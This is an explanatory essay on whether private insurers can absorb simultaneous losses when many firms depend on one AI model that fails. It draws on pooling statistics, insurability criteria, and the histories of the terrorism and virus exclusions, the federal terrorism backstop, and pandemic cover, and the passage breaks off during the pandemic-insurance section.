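# Can private insurers carry correlated failures of shared AI models?

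## How insurance pools losses, and what a shared cause does to the pool

Many firms now build or run their products on a few general-purpose AI models, each from a single provider. Suppose the provider of a widely used model ships an update that makes it give wrong answers to a common kind of request, and a week passes before anyone traces the fault. By then an accountancy has filed bad tax returns, a lender has approved loans it should have refused, and a few thousand other firms have had losses of their own. These firms have only the model in common, and they all claim on their insurance in the same week. Could private insurers pay those claims, and would they have agreed to cover such losses?

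An insurer can promise each customer far more than that customer pays in because its customers' losses come at different times and for different reasons. A shared AI model, meaning a general-purpose model from one provider on which many otherwise unrelated firms depend, can make all those losses happen at the same time and for the same reason. This timing is a greater difficulty than the total amount, since insurers pay very large claims every year. Insurers call losses correlated when a common cause strikes many policyholders together, and they use the term accumulation for the total an insurer could owe from one event across all its policies.

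### The working parts of a policy

A firm that buys insurance pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses up to a policy limit. The premium includes the expected cost of claims, a safety loading for bad luck and for mistakes in the estimate, and a charge for the insurer's expenses (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015, *Insurability of Cyber Risk*).

Premiums cover an ordinary year. For bad years, the insurer holds capital, which is money beyond what it has set aside for expected claims. Regulators set a minimum. The glossary in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual yardstick as a 1-in-200-year loss, a yearly total that the insurer has a 0.5% chance of exceeding. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and has an interest in the larger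 AI insurance market the report argues for, but the report's definitions are standard.) Investors who supply capital want a return, which policyholders fund through their premiums.

Insurers buy reinsurance from other companies, called reinsurers, which take on part of the insurers' losses in exchange for a premium. An exclusion is policy wording that removes a named cause or kind of loss from cover, leaving that loss with the policyholder.

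Business-interruption cover pays for income that a firm loses while it cannot operate. Insurers have traditionally sold it alongside property insurance and paid only after physical damage, such as a fire. A faulty AI model can stop a firm's work without causing any such damage. Some cyber policies pay for profits lost to a hacking attack, and a variant called contingent business-interruption cover pays when a supplier's failure stops the policyholder's work. Trout and colleagues count AI model providers among such suppliers.

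### Why a pool is steadier than its members

Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, describes an apparent paradox. An insurer has to build a stable company by taking on other people's uncertainties, yet it usually becomes more stable as it takes on more of them. The reason is statistical, and a short formula shows how this effect works and when it stops.

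Take N policies with the same expected loss. Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly loss on one policy, a measure of how far the loss typically strays from its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two policies: zero if a loss on one carries no information about the other, and one if they always move together. The variance of the total loss is the sum of the N separate variances plus a term for every pair, which comes to Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ². Dividing by N² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy:

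σ√((1 + (N−1)ρ) / N)

If ρ is zero, this standard deviation shrinks to σ/√N. A pool a hundred times larger then has an average loss ten times steadier, and with enough policies the insurer can charge little more than the expected loss. If ρ is above zero, the standard deviation falls at first but levels off at σ√ρ, however many policies the insurer sells. A pool with correlation ρ can therefore never be steadier than a pool of 1/ρ independent policies, which is 25 policies at a correlation of 0.04.

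*Towards a Sustainable Agricultural Credit Guarantee Scheme* (2020) describes the benefit of pooling as "not loss reduction but risk reduction". A bigger pool can lower the safety margin and overheads that each member pays for, but not the member's share of the expected claims. Pooling also does not require perfect independence. Berliner allows that a new risk can help an insurer even if it is related to those already on the books, provided it reduces the fluctuation in results relative to premium income. Some correlation is normal, but how much is too much depends on what happens in the worst years, which the formula alone does not show.

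### A pool of 10,000 policies

Imagine an insurer with 10,000 policies of $1 million each. Every policy has a 1% chance a year of a full loss, so the insurer expects 100 losses and pays out $100 million in an average year.

If the losses are independent, the actual number stays close to 100. The 1-in-200-year loss is about $126 million, so the insurer needs about $26 million in capital beyond its expected losses. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, it costs $2.6 million a year, or $260 for each of the 10,000 policies.

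Suppose instead that some losses share a cause, but the average loss stays the same. Each year, 0.8% of the policies fail on their own, and there is a 1% chance of a shared event that hits 20% of the policies. The separate failures cost an average of $80 million a year. The shared event costs $2 billion when it happens, or an average of $20 million a year. Expected losses are still $100 million a year (ignoring the few policies that would fail both ways), and each policyholder still faces about a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

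| | All losses independent | With the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly losses | $100 million | $100 million |
| Correlation between two policies | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1-in-200-year loss | about $126 million | about $2.08 billion |
| Capital above expected losses | about $26 million | about $1.98 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 10% | about $2.6 million | about $198 million |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | about $10,260 | about $29,800 |

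A correlation of 0.04 nearly triples the premium here, though it would look negligible in most fields. Selling more policies does not help much. Going from 100 policies to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the average loss only from about $22,200 to $19,900, whereas if losses were independent it would fall from $9,950 to $995. Each extra policy also adds about $200,000 to what the insurer would owe in the shared event. Trout and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which a single loss can be far larger than the rest of the book and every new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

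The problem lies in the most extreme losses. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) summarises work by Cooke and Kousky, who name three features of catastrophic risks: fat tails, small correlations between individual risks, and tail dependence. Two risks are tail dependent if the chance of an extreme loss from one, given an extreme loss from the other, does not approach zero as the threshold for "extreme" rises. An overall correlation figure can hide most of this dependence. If two insurers split the 10,000 policies, their results are independent in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year each owes about a billion dollars.

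Marine insurers faced losses from a shared cause long before computers. French privateers attacked an Anglo-Dutch fleet of about 400 merchant ships carrying very valuable cargo. Because the ships were sailing together, they were all exposed to the same attack. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2019) puts the losses at around £1 million and reports that 33 underwriters went bankrupt.

The $198 million is too high if the same capital also backs other pools. A large reinsurer carries many catastrophes at once, and if they are unrelated it can hold the same capital against all of them, as reinsurers do for hurricanes and earthquakes. With ten pools like the one above, each with its own shared event, the chance of two such events in the same year is about 0.43%, just inside the 1-in-200 standard, so the reinsurer needs capital for only one. That is roughly $1.9 billion for all ten pools,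 and the capital cost per policy drops from $19,800 to about $1,900. Nakano (2016), in *On a law of large numbers for insurance risks*, proves a related result for a single catastrophe, where the risk is diversified by dividing one loss among many reinsurers or investors instead of averaging many losses.

This works only if the ten events are separate. If firms in all the pools depend on the same AI model, a failure of that model is a single event, and the reinsurer needs capital for ten pools' losses at once. Spreading risk across countries separates a Florida hurricane from a Japanese earthquake, but it gives no protection against a fault in software that runs in both places. Berliner adds that the number of companies able to carry risk is finite, and that each further division of the risk costs money, until the cost exceeds the benefit.

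### Berliner's criteria of insurability

Pooling is one part of a broader test of whether a risk is insurable. Baruch Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for insurability in his 1982 book, *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, and researchers have since applied them to terrorism, climate and cyber risk. *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) sorts them into actuarial, market and societal conditions. In plain words, the criteria are as follows.

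| Criterion | What it asks |
|---|---|
| *Actuarial* | |
| Randomness of loss | Do losses strike by chance and independently of one another, and can the insurer estimate how often? |
| Maximum possible loss | Could the insurer survive the worst single event? |
| Average loss per event | Is the typical loss moderate? |
| Loss exposure | Is the pool large enough for averages to settle down? |
| Information asymmetry | Can the insurer tell careful customers from careless ones, and will they stay careful once they have cover? |
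| *Market* | |
| Insurance premium | Does the price cover the insurer's costs, and can buyers afford it? |
| Cover limits | Will the insurer pay enough to make the policy worth having? |
| *Societal* | |
| Public policy | Does the cover fit society's values, for instance by giving no encouragement to crime? |
| Legal restrictions | Does the law allow it? |

The criteria have changed slightly in use. Berliner's exposure criterion required frequent losses, but Biener and Eling require a large pool instead, partly because frequent small claims cost too much to process. They also require the premium to cover all relevant costs, including the cost of capital, where Berliner required a sufficient return on capital. Both versions of the premium criterion count against the 10,000-policy pool, because its price rises through the cost of capital.

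The criteria call for judgement, and the application to cyber risk shows how an insurer can meet them on paper while still holding a serious accumulation of risk. Biener and colleagues took 994 cyber incidents from a database of publicly reported losses between 1971 and 2009. Several earlier authors had argued that cyber losses break the independence criterion, because firms run similar systems with the same weaknesses. Yet only 16.8% of the incidents involved a loss at another firm as well. But an insurer would see mostly isolated incidents whether or not a $2 billion event was possible. In the 10,000-policy pool, four-fifths of the expected losses come from firms that fail on their own, and in 99 years out of 100 all the actual losses do.

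The same study judged the maximum possible loss from cyber risk manageable, in part because insurers cap what each policy pays. But these caps only weakly limit the total loss from a single event. In the example, each policy has a limit of $1 million, so 2,000 policies that reach it still add up to $2 billion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that shared AI models fail the criteria on independence, bounded loss and affordable premium.

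### Price, capital and demand

When people in the industry call a risk uninsurable, they can mean that nobody can price the loss, that nobody will commit capital even though the price is clear, or that both price and capital exist but the premium is more than any buyer will pay. People often confuse these problems, but each needs a different remedy. Pricing needs better data and models, missing capital has to come from other sources, and a lack of buyers calls for making cover cheaper or compulsory.

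**Can the loss be priced?** Claims records are a poor guide to a rare shared event. An insurer that held the 10,000-policy pool for ten years would have a 90% chance of never seeing the event, so it has to estimate the loss from other sources, such as engineering studies or scenarios. If the true chance of the event is 2% a year rather than 1%, or if the event hits 40% of the policies rather than 20%, expected losses rise by $20 million. The first error barely changes the capital requirement, but the second doubles it to nearly $4 billion. So an insurer most needs to know how many of its customers depend on the same thing, which it can find out only by asking them or their suppliers.

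Insurers can sometimes assess a risk accurately with little data. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy, despite having data on very few of them.

Nuclear power also shows that insurers can have a usable price for a risk but only limited capital to cover it. Under the American scheme described in the same report, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion above that, and the government stands behind the rest.

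The regulatory standard can also miss the shared event. If the event in the example were a 1-in-300-year event, it would fall outside the 1-in-200 standard. The 1-in-200-year loss would drop to under $110 million, although the event would still cost $2 billion. An insurer that held only the capital the standard required would look sound until the event happened, and would then be unable to pay all its policyholders' claims.

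A buyer in the correlated pool pays $29,800 for cover that costs $10,260 in the independent pool, though both buyers face the same 1% chance of losing $1 million. A firm that the loss would ruin may still think the cover worth buying, but one that could absorb the loss probably will not, and this need not be a mistake. Kousky and Cooke, whose model *Quantitative Methods in Finance* reproduces, conclude that homeowners can rationally decline disaster insurance even with perfect information about the risk. The insurer in that model must keep its chance of insolvency below a set level, so it has to pay for capital or reinsurance against the worst years. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) also cites evidence from disaster insurance that passing on risk costs more as cover extends to more severe layers of loss.

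Insurers can keep prices down by setting high deductibles and low limits. Early cyber insurers did this, which made their policies of little value to firms' risk managers. Biener and colleagues quote surveys from around 2013 in which about 6% of large American companies and 10% of European ones had bought cyber cover. They attribute the low uptake to expensive premiums and ambiguous wording, among other things.

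An insurer can charge less by excluding the shared event from the policy. If the insurer in the example covers only the separate failures, its expected losses fall to $80 million, its 1-in-200-year loss to about $104 million, and the premium to about $8,240. The exclusion removes $2,000 a year in expected claims for the average policyholder and cuts the premium by more than $21,500. Few buyers would pay nearly eleven times the expected loss to keep that cover, and an insurer that insisted on including it would lose customers to a competitor that did not.

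## 2001–2006: Insurers exclude terrorism, then viruses

Excluding the shared event is the simplest way to keep a policy cheap, and American insurers did it twice within five years. In the winter of 2001–02 they excluded terrorism from most large firms' policies, while builders and banks complained and Congress held hearings. These exclusions led to a public backstop, a government promise made in advance to pay part of insured losses above a set level. In 2006 insurers began to exclude viruses and bacteria. This drew little public notice and led to no backstop, and most of the virus exclusions were still in place when COVID-19 arrived.

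### Terrorism cover before and after September 2001

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, ordinary commercial policies covered terrorism. *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, called this cover "a normal feature of insurance contracts". Some policies named terrorism, while others neither named nor excluded it. The industry calls the second kind silent cover, under which the insurer may owe money for a cause the policy doesn't mention. Insurers had not charged for terrorism cover because they thought the risk too low to identify or price separately, according to Hillman's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), testimony from the same office.

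Early estimates of the insured loss ranged from $30 billion to $70 billion, according to Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004) in *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*. In February 2002, Hillman put it at about $50 billion and expected reinsurers to pay two-thirds. GAO (2004) cited industry experts who put it at about $40 billion.

The industry could pay these losses. Insurers told the White House that they would not invoke the war exclusions in their policies, and state regulators judged the losses large but manageable. *Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Holtz-Eakin, 2005), testimony from the director of the Congressional Budget Office, shows that the net worth of American property and casualty insurers fell from $319 billion to $290 billion in 2001. The net worth of American reinsurers fell by a larger share, from about $52 billion to $42 billion.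 Both groups worried more about the next attack, whose likelihood and size nobody could estimate. Maurice Greenberg, the head of the insurer AIG, called insurance "an industry with finite capital."

Reinsurers were able to exclude terrorism sooner than primary insurers, the companies that sell to the public. Regulators do not control the price or terms of reinsurance, which they treat as a contract between sophisticated parties. Most reinsurance contracts came up for renewal at the start of January 2002, and reinsurers excluded terrorism from nearly all of them. In most states, primary insurers needed approval to change their policy wording. They also usually had to give customers 30 to 60 days' notice, and their policies renewed throughout the year. An insurer could therefore cover terrorism without reinsurance for up to a year. Hillman warned that an attack in that period could bankrupt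 some otherwise healthy companies.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, filed a terrorism exclusion in every state in October 2001. The first draft excluded terrorism losses of any size. Regulators objected and negotiated a narrower version through their national body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC 2002). This version applied only if insured losses from related attacks within 72 hours exceeded $25 million in total or, for liability policies, if the attacks caused 50 deaths or serious injuries. It still excluded losses of any size from nuclear attacks and from overt biological or chemical attacks.

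The threshold meant that insurers paid all losses if the total came to $24 million, but nothing if it came to $26 million. One state regulator complained that even a minor incident in a business district would end cover. NAIC officials defended the figure on solvency grounds, telling Hillman that a $25 million loss would threaten any one of 886 insurers, about 44% of those writing commercial lines, if it bore the loss alone.

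By the end of the first week of January, 35 jurisdictions had accepted the ISO wording, and the number reached 47 by January 17 (45 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico). The five states that had not accepted it, California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, made up more than 35% of the American commercial market. Insurers could already exclude terrorism from large buyers' policies in those states, because state rules on wording did not apply to those buyers.

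Regulators had some misgivings about the exclusions, but Terri Vaughan, the NAIC's president, wrote that they could not put home and car insurers at risk to force cover for something nobody could quantify. The NAIC recommended that the approvals lapse 15 working days after the President signed a federal programme into law. It discouraged exclusions in home and car insurance, and state law prevented insurers from excluding two other large exposures. Workers' compensation had to cover injuries at work whatever their cause, and in about 29 states property insurers had to pay for fires even if terrorists had started them.

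Vaughan reported that most small and medium-sized businesses still had terrorism cover in February 2002, but exclusions were "essentially universal" among the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies.

### What the missing cover did to building and lending

Hillman's testimony includes property owners' accounts of trying to buy terrorism cover. One large real estate firm had $1 billion of cover, including terrorism, until October 2001. Because capital was short, it then found only one insurer willing to quote for terrorism, for at most $25 million. Another buyer found the $300 million of cover that a lender wanted, but it cost $6 million a year, and the budget for all the building's insurance was $750,000. The purchase fell through because the buyer could not afford the cover. Hillman noted that GAO could not independently validate each account.

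Trade bodies added up cases like these. ALTA's *More Than $8 Billion In Commercial Property Deals Killed, Delayed Or Changed* (2002) reports a Mortgage Bankers Association survey in which 25 firms attributed $3.7 billion of cancelled deals and $4.5 billion of delayed or repriced ones to the lack of cover. In September, ENR's *Survey* (2002) reports, the Real Estate Roundtable counted more than 200 cancelled or slowed transactions worth $11.5 billion. A month later President Bush spoke of over $15.5 billion in stalled construction. The lenders and property owners who answered these surveys stood to gain from a federal programme, and in a recession the deals they blamed on insurance may have had other problems. In the Roundtable's survey, 21 of 28 respondents had managed to buy terrorism insurance that year.

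Broader measures show much less damage. PropertyCasualty360's *Loans Don't Tell Full Story On Terrorism Risk* (2002) reports that in a Federal Reserve survey that April, 90% of domestic banks said their rejection rate for loans on high-profile properties was about the same as before the attacks, and about 80% saw little or no change in demand. Supporters of a backstop replied that the credit-rating agency Moody's was about to downgrade securities backed by commercial mortgages. Yet Holtz-Eakin found that the extra interest investors required on such securities was lower in summer 2002 than before September 11. He concluded that the shock to insurance had not spilled over to the general economy, partly because investors can spread their money across buildings in many cities.

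The market was also recovering without federal help. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *A Proposed Federal Backstop for Terrorism Insurance and Reinsurance* (2002), a statement by a mostly academic group, reports that insurers and reinsurers raised more than $30 billion in new capital in the year after the attacks. Limits on separate terrorism policies had risen from about $250 million to as much as $1 billion, though prices were often high. The Consumer Federation of America withdrew its earlier support for broad federal help, according to CU Times' *CFA report says there is no terrorism insurance crisis* (2002).

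Brown and colleagues looked for signs of the harm in share prices. If missing insurance was holding back banks, builders and property companies, their shares should have risen on news that Congress would restore it. They tracked six industries through thirteen legislative events, from the first proposals in October 2001 to the signing of the law in November 2002, and compared each firm's return with the return predicted from the wider market. The reaction was mostly negative. Around the final Senate vote and the signing, shares of insurers, banks, transport firms and real estate investment trusts fell significantly in most of the periods tested, while shares of construction firms did not change significantly.

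Insurers' share prices may have fallen because the law took away their freedom to refuse the risk. The fall in real estate trusts' share prices is harder to reconcile with a severe shortage of terrorism cover, since the trusts were supposed to be among the law's main beneficiaries. Brown and colleagues suggest that investors expected the law to hold back better private solutions, or to replace more generous aid after an attack. They also acknowledge that share prices do not measure the welfare of the whole economy.

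Terrorism cover was scarce for prominent buildings in a few city centres, but the shortage did little measurable damage nationally. Trout and colleagues, who argue for early action on AI insurance, overstate the effect when they write that the collapse of terrorism cover "froze construction". The evidence has a large gap, though, because Hillman expected the worst consequences to follow a second attack, when uninsured firms would have to bear the losses themselves, and no second attack on that scale came.

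### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act works

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 as a three-year measure. It has the government act as a reinsurer above a certain level of loss, without charging insurers a premium in advance. The current terms, in the U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, apply in this order:

1. **Offer.** Every insurer selling the commercial lines covered by the Act must offer terrorism cover on materially the same terms as its cover for other causes. It may charge for this, and the customer may decline.
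2. **Certification.** After an attack, the Treasury Secretary decides whether to certify it as an act of terrorism, in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary cannot certify an attack with insured losses of $5 million or less. No court can review the decision.
3. **Trigger.** The Treasury pays only if certified losses across the industry exceed $200 million in the year.
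4. **Deductible.** Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of the premium it earned in the covered lines in the previous year.
5. **Federal share.** The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
6. **Cap.** Once insured losses for the year pass $100 billion, the Treasury pays nothing towards the excess, and neither does any insurer that has met its deductible. Policyholders bear the rest.
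7. **Recoupment.** The Treasury recovers some or all of its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies.

Suppose the industry trigger is met, and an insurer that earned $1 billion of premium in the covered lines last year now has $700 million of certified losses. The insurer bears the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, which is another $100 million. It pays $300 million in total, and the Treasury pays $400 million.

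The original terms were more generous to insurers, as the same case shows.

| | 2003 terms | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Acting for a foreign person or interest | Any |
| Industry loss needed for federal payment | Over $5 million | Over $200 million |
| Insurer's deductible | 7% of premium | 20% of premium |
| Federal share above the deductible | 90% | 80% |
| Insurer pays, of $700 million | $133 million | $300 million |
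| Treasury pays | $567 million | $400 million |

The $400 million is closer to a loan than a gift, because the Treasury collects surcharges from commercial policyholders, including those who declined terrorism cover. To set the total, it starts with the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years, or the year's total insured losses if those are smaller. It then subtracts what insurers have paid from their own funds and must collect 140% of the difference. If the $700 million were the year's only certified loss, the difference would be $400 million and the surcharges would total $560 million. After a very large attack, insurers' own payments could exceed the three-year average. Recovery would then be at the Treasury's discretion, and taxpayers might bear a loss.

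A scheme like this shrinks a correlated loss for the insurer but leaves it large. The pool of 10,000 policies in the previous section brings in about $300 million in yearly premium, and a shared event costs the insurer $2 billion. If the Act's terms applied to that event, the insurer would pay a $60 million deductible and $388 million of the rest. The total of $448 million is less than a quarter of the original loss, but still about one and a half times the yearly premium. The Act also excludes some lines of insurance, including professional liability, which covers firms such as accountancies against claims over bad work.

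Brown and colleagues explain that the federal cover was free at first because its designers did not want a bureaucracy to collect premiums and doubted that the government could set the right price. Economists objected that private reinsurers cannot compete with a price of zero, and that cheap insurance gives owners less reason to make their buildings safer. Holtz-Eakin shared the second concern but said nobody knew how large the effect was. He also argued that the Act moved the cost of attacks from property owners to taxpayers without reducing it.

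The Act did bring cover back. Holtz-Eakin cites figures from the broker Marsh showing that the price of terrorism cover fell from over 10% of a typical property premium in early 2003 to about 4% in the third quarter of 2004. The share of large companies buying it rose from 26% to 44% in the year to that quarter. Prices fell partly because insurers rebuilt their capital and learned to model attacks. Private reinsurance for terrorism remained small, at $4 billion to $6 billion in 2004.

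Insurance trade groups paid for a study by the economists Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Deal, who concluded that extending the Act would strengthen the economy, according to Insurance Journal's *Industry-Backed Study Claims TRIA Extension Would Strengthen U.S. Economy* (2004). Congress has renewed the Act four times, and the industry is seeking a fifth renewal before the programme expires at the end of 2027. Hemenway (2026) notes in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that no certified attack has ever triggered the programme. Its effect on the supply of cover is well documented, but its system for paying claims has never been used.

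### The virus exclusion of 2006

ISO filed its next major exclusion on July 6, 2006, three years after the SARS outbreak and while health authorities were worried about avian flu. *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006), a circular to insurers, announced a one-page form, CP 01 40 07 06, that an insurer could attach to a standard commercial property policy. ISO submitted the form in every jurisdiction where it makes filings, with slightly different wording in a few, and proposed an effective date of January 1, 2007.

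The central sentence excludes loss "caused by or resulting from any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" capable of causing illness. The paragraph before it applies this exclusion to every kind of cover in the policy and names three that would matter to a business in a pandemic. These are business income, the usual American term for business-interruption cover; extra expense, the added cost of continuing to operate; and action of civil authority, which pays when a government order closes off the premises. Under a further paragraph, the exclusion cannot be read to create cover that the policy would otherwise deny.

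The virus exclusion was far broader than the one for terrorism. It had no $25 million threshold, so it excluded a single restaurant's loss from contaminated food as well as losses from a national epidemic. It also had no expiry date and did not depend on whether Congress set up a programme.

According to the explanation attached for regulators, property policies already had a pollution exclusion that covered contamination broadly, but viruses and bacteria deserved particular attention. Its examples were listeria growing in milk, rotavirus, SARS, influenza, legionella and anthrax. Such contamination could lead to claims for spoiled goods, cleaning buildings and business interruption.

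ISO then told regulators that property policies "have not been a source of recovery" for losses of this kind. It said it was worried that "the specter of pandemic" might lead to claims that tried to expand cover "contrary to policy intent". On this account, the exclusion removed no cover and only stated what insurers had always meant. The circular and its attachments mention no reduction in premium, which is consistent with that account, since insurers would have had nothing to refund for cover they had never provided.

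Lawyers for policyholders later used the filing against insurers. Chambers' *How Insurers' Failure to Exclude Losses Caused by COVID-19 Impacts Your Coverage* argues that ISO would not have needed a separate exclusion if a virus could never cause the physical loss or damage these policies require. The argument has some force, but it is weaker than it seems because insurers often exclude things they believe they do not cover, to avoid the cost of lawsuits. ISO gave regulators that reason too.

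The filing leaves more doubt about existing cover than its main claim suggests. It says that buildings and goods "could arguably become contaminated", that the parties might disagree over whether this was property damage, and that some courts read pollution exclusions narrowly. A policyholder in 2005 therefore had at least a chance of being paid after an outbreak, and the new form was meant to remove it. This was silent cover, much as terrorism cover had often been before 2001. But insurers had paid for the September 11 attacks, so they could not plausibly tell regulators that terrorism had never been covered.

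Other virus exclusions followed within months. Insurance Journal (2006) reported in November that the American Association of Insurance Services, another body that drafts standard wording, was filing its own exclusion countrywide because of a possible avian flu pandemic. It applied to commercial and farm policies and excluded any loss "relating to" a disease-causing organism, as well as losses caused by one. ISO's *Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus or Bacteria* (2006) added nearly the same text to ISO's package policy for small businesses.

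By the pandemic, virus exclusions were common, and insurers were still using the July 2006 edition of the form, CP 01 40 07 06. A law firm advising policyholders wrote on JD Supra in 2021 that the form was used industry-wide and that most policies had a virus exclusion. Courts usually enforced the exclusion.

### Two routes of an exclusion cascade

In an exclusion cascade, an exclusion spreads from reinsurers to insurers to policyholders, or from one insurer to its competitors, until cover is hard to buy. The terrorism and virus exclusions show that it can spread either way.

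The first route to exclusion begins when reinsurers stop covering a cause. Insurers that still cover it must then hold the whole risk until they can exclude it too. Regulators must choose between less cover for policyholders and weaker insurers, and in January 2002 nearly all of them chose to protect the insurers. Canadian Underwriter's *U.S. insurers remain steadfast on terrorism exclusions* (2002) notes that ISO's exclusion wording came out just before most terrorism reinsurance expired.

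The second route is through a shared drafting body, which writes an exclusion once and files it in every state so that any member company can attach it to its policies. ISO's forms are optional, but in 2001 it offered the terrorism wording free even to insurers that were not its customers. Terrorism exclusions therefore spread by both routes at once. The virus filing gives pandemics, disputed claims and the courts as its reasons, and never mentions reinsurers.

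| | Terrorism, 2001–02 | Viruses and bacteria, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims | About $40 billion, which insurers were paying | None recovered under property policies, according to ISO |
| Pressure from reinsurers | Strong, from January 1, 2002 | None mentioned in the filing |
| Smallest loss excluded | Over $25 million across the industry, for most attacks | Any |
| Expiry | After a federal programme became law | None |

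Insurers can remove silent cover especially easily by copying one another's exclusions. An insurer that never charged for a cause can exclude it without having to cut the premium or explain why it hasn't, as it would for a cause it had priced. Few customers will object to losing cover they did not know they had. Once most competitors have excluded the cause, an insurer that still covers it also has to worry about attracting the customers most exposed to it.

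How an exclusion spreads also affects how long it lasts. Pressure from reinsurers eases when capital returns, and coverage limits for terrorism were rising within a year, before Congress had acted. An exclusion that spreads by copying does not depend on a shortage of capital, so new capital does not reverse it. The cover returns only if someone wants it enough to pay for it specifically.

### Why only terrorism got a backstop

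Terrorism exclusions immediately caused trouble for banks, builders and property owners, who had influence in Washington and now had reason to lobby. Commercial mortgages usually require the borrower to insure the building against all risks, so an owner whose policy excluded terrorism could be in breach of the loan without missing a payment. Hillman describes a developer with more than a hundred buildings and over 30 lenders who faced this problem in March 2002. The lender to a large midwestern mall bought a $100 million terrorism policy itself and demanded the $750,000 premium from the owners, who went to court to stop it. A virus doesn't damage the building, so a lender has less reason to insist on cover against it, even though the owner of a closed hotel may struggle to repay the loan.

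Insurers wanted federal help with terrorism as well. Within two weeks of the attacks, their executives proposed a national pool modelled on the one Britain created in 1993 after IRA bombings. The White House rejected the pool, partly because it feared the pool would become permanent, but offered its own temporary scheme in October 2001. State regulators supported federal action from September onwards and approved the exclusions on terms that let federal action override them. In its 2006 filing on viruses, ISO asked regulators only to approve a form.

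In November 2001 the House passed a bill to create a terrorism backstop, but the Senate adjourned in December without passing one, mainly because of a dispute over limits on lawsuits. Terrorism exclusions spread for most of 2002 before the two chambers agreed on a bill in an all-night session after the midterm elections.

Timing may explain much of the difference. Congress acted on terrorism after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, whereas the virus exclusion came before the loss it was written to exclude. Two cases cannot show whether lenders, insurers or the attack itself mattered most. But a government can respond to an exclusion only if someone tells it that cover has disappeared, and in 2006 ISO told regulators that policies had not covered viruses even before the exclusion.

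## 2017–2021: Pandemic insurance before and during COVID-19, and the backstops proposed

By 2018, a business whose property policy excluded viruses could buy separate pandemic cover, but hardly any did. When governments closed businesses in the spring of 2020, most owners had no insurance for the loss. Legislators in several American states proposed to make insurers pay anyway, and insurers and members of Congress drew up plans for a public backstop. None of these proposals became law, and governments paid businesses directly.

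### Pandemic cover on sale before 2020

In May 2018 the insurance broker Marsh launched PathogenRX, a policy that covered income lost in an epidemic even if the buyer's property was undamaged. Munich Re underwrote it, and Metabiota, a firm that models epidemics, supplied the analysis. The policy was parametric, meaning it paid when an agreed measurement crossed a threshold. *Public-Private Solutions to Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Jarzabkowski et al., 2021), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, lists triggers such as death counts, alerts from health authorities and an index of public sentiment. Parametric policies pay quickly and leave little to dispute in court, but the buyer carries basis risk, the chance of a heavy loss that does not meet the trigger.

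Marsh aimed the policy at industries that depend on crowds and travel, such as hotels, airlines and casinos, according to Doyle (2020), who testified to Congress for the company. Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020) reports that no company had bought it before COVID-19, but Schanz and colleagues count one buyer, an American health care provider.

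Organisers of large events could already buy cancellation insurance that covered disease. Schanz and colleagues cite a press report that Wimbledon's organisers had bought pandemic cover every year since the 2003 SARS outbreak, and that the insurance paid out almost half of what they lost by cancelling the 2020 tournament.

In July 2017 the World Bank bought pandemic cover for poor countries by issuing catastrophe bonds and signing similar contracts with insurers. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose their principal to the insured party if a defined disaster occurs. Together the bonds and contracts could pay up to $425 million. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus could trigger payment of all of the riskier $150 million class but only a sixth of the other $275 million, so the maximum for COVID-19 was about $196 million.

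Before any money was paid, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, at least 250 people had to die in member countries eligible for World Bank development lending, more than one country had to have 20 deaths, and cases had to be growing exponentially. COVID-19 first met the growth condition on March 31, 2020, but the independent firm doing the calculation needed another two weeks of data and reported the result in mid-April. The poorest countries had 4,653 cases when the outbreak met the conditions and 35,195 by April 24, according to Artemis, a news site on catastrophe bonds. On April 27, the Bank allocated the full $195.84 million to 64 countries.

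Donor governments had paid $107.2 million in premiums, less than the poor countries received from the cover. But *Securitizing Pandemic Risk Insurance* (2022) reports that the payout was widely criticized as too small and too late to stop the disease. The strict conditions protected investors from paying for outbreaks that faded on their own, but they also delayed payment for an outbreak that kept spreading. The Bank did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020.

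### Too few buyers, then too little capacity

PathogenRX seems to have failed for lack of demand, since the policy was on sale and supply had not run out. Steve Christenson, an executive at a Marsh subsidiary, told Twin Cities Business that companies had not felt the risk was there or was worth the premium. These are different obstacles, because a warning may persuade a firm that underestimates the risk, but a firm may understand the risk and still find the price too high.

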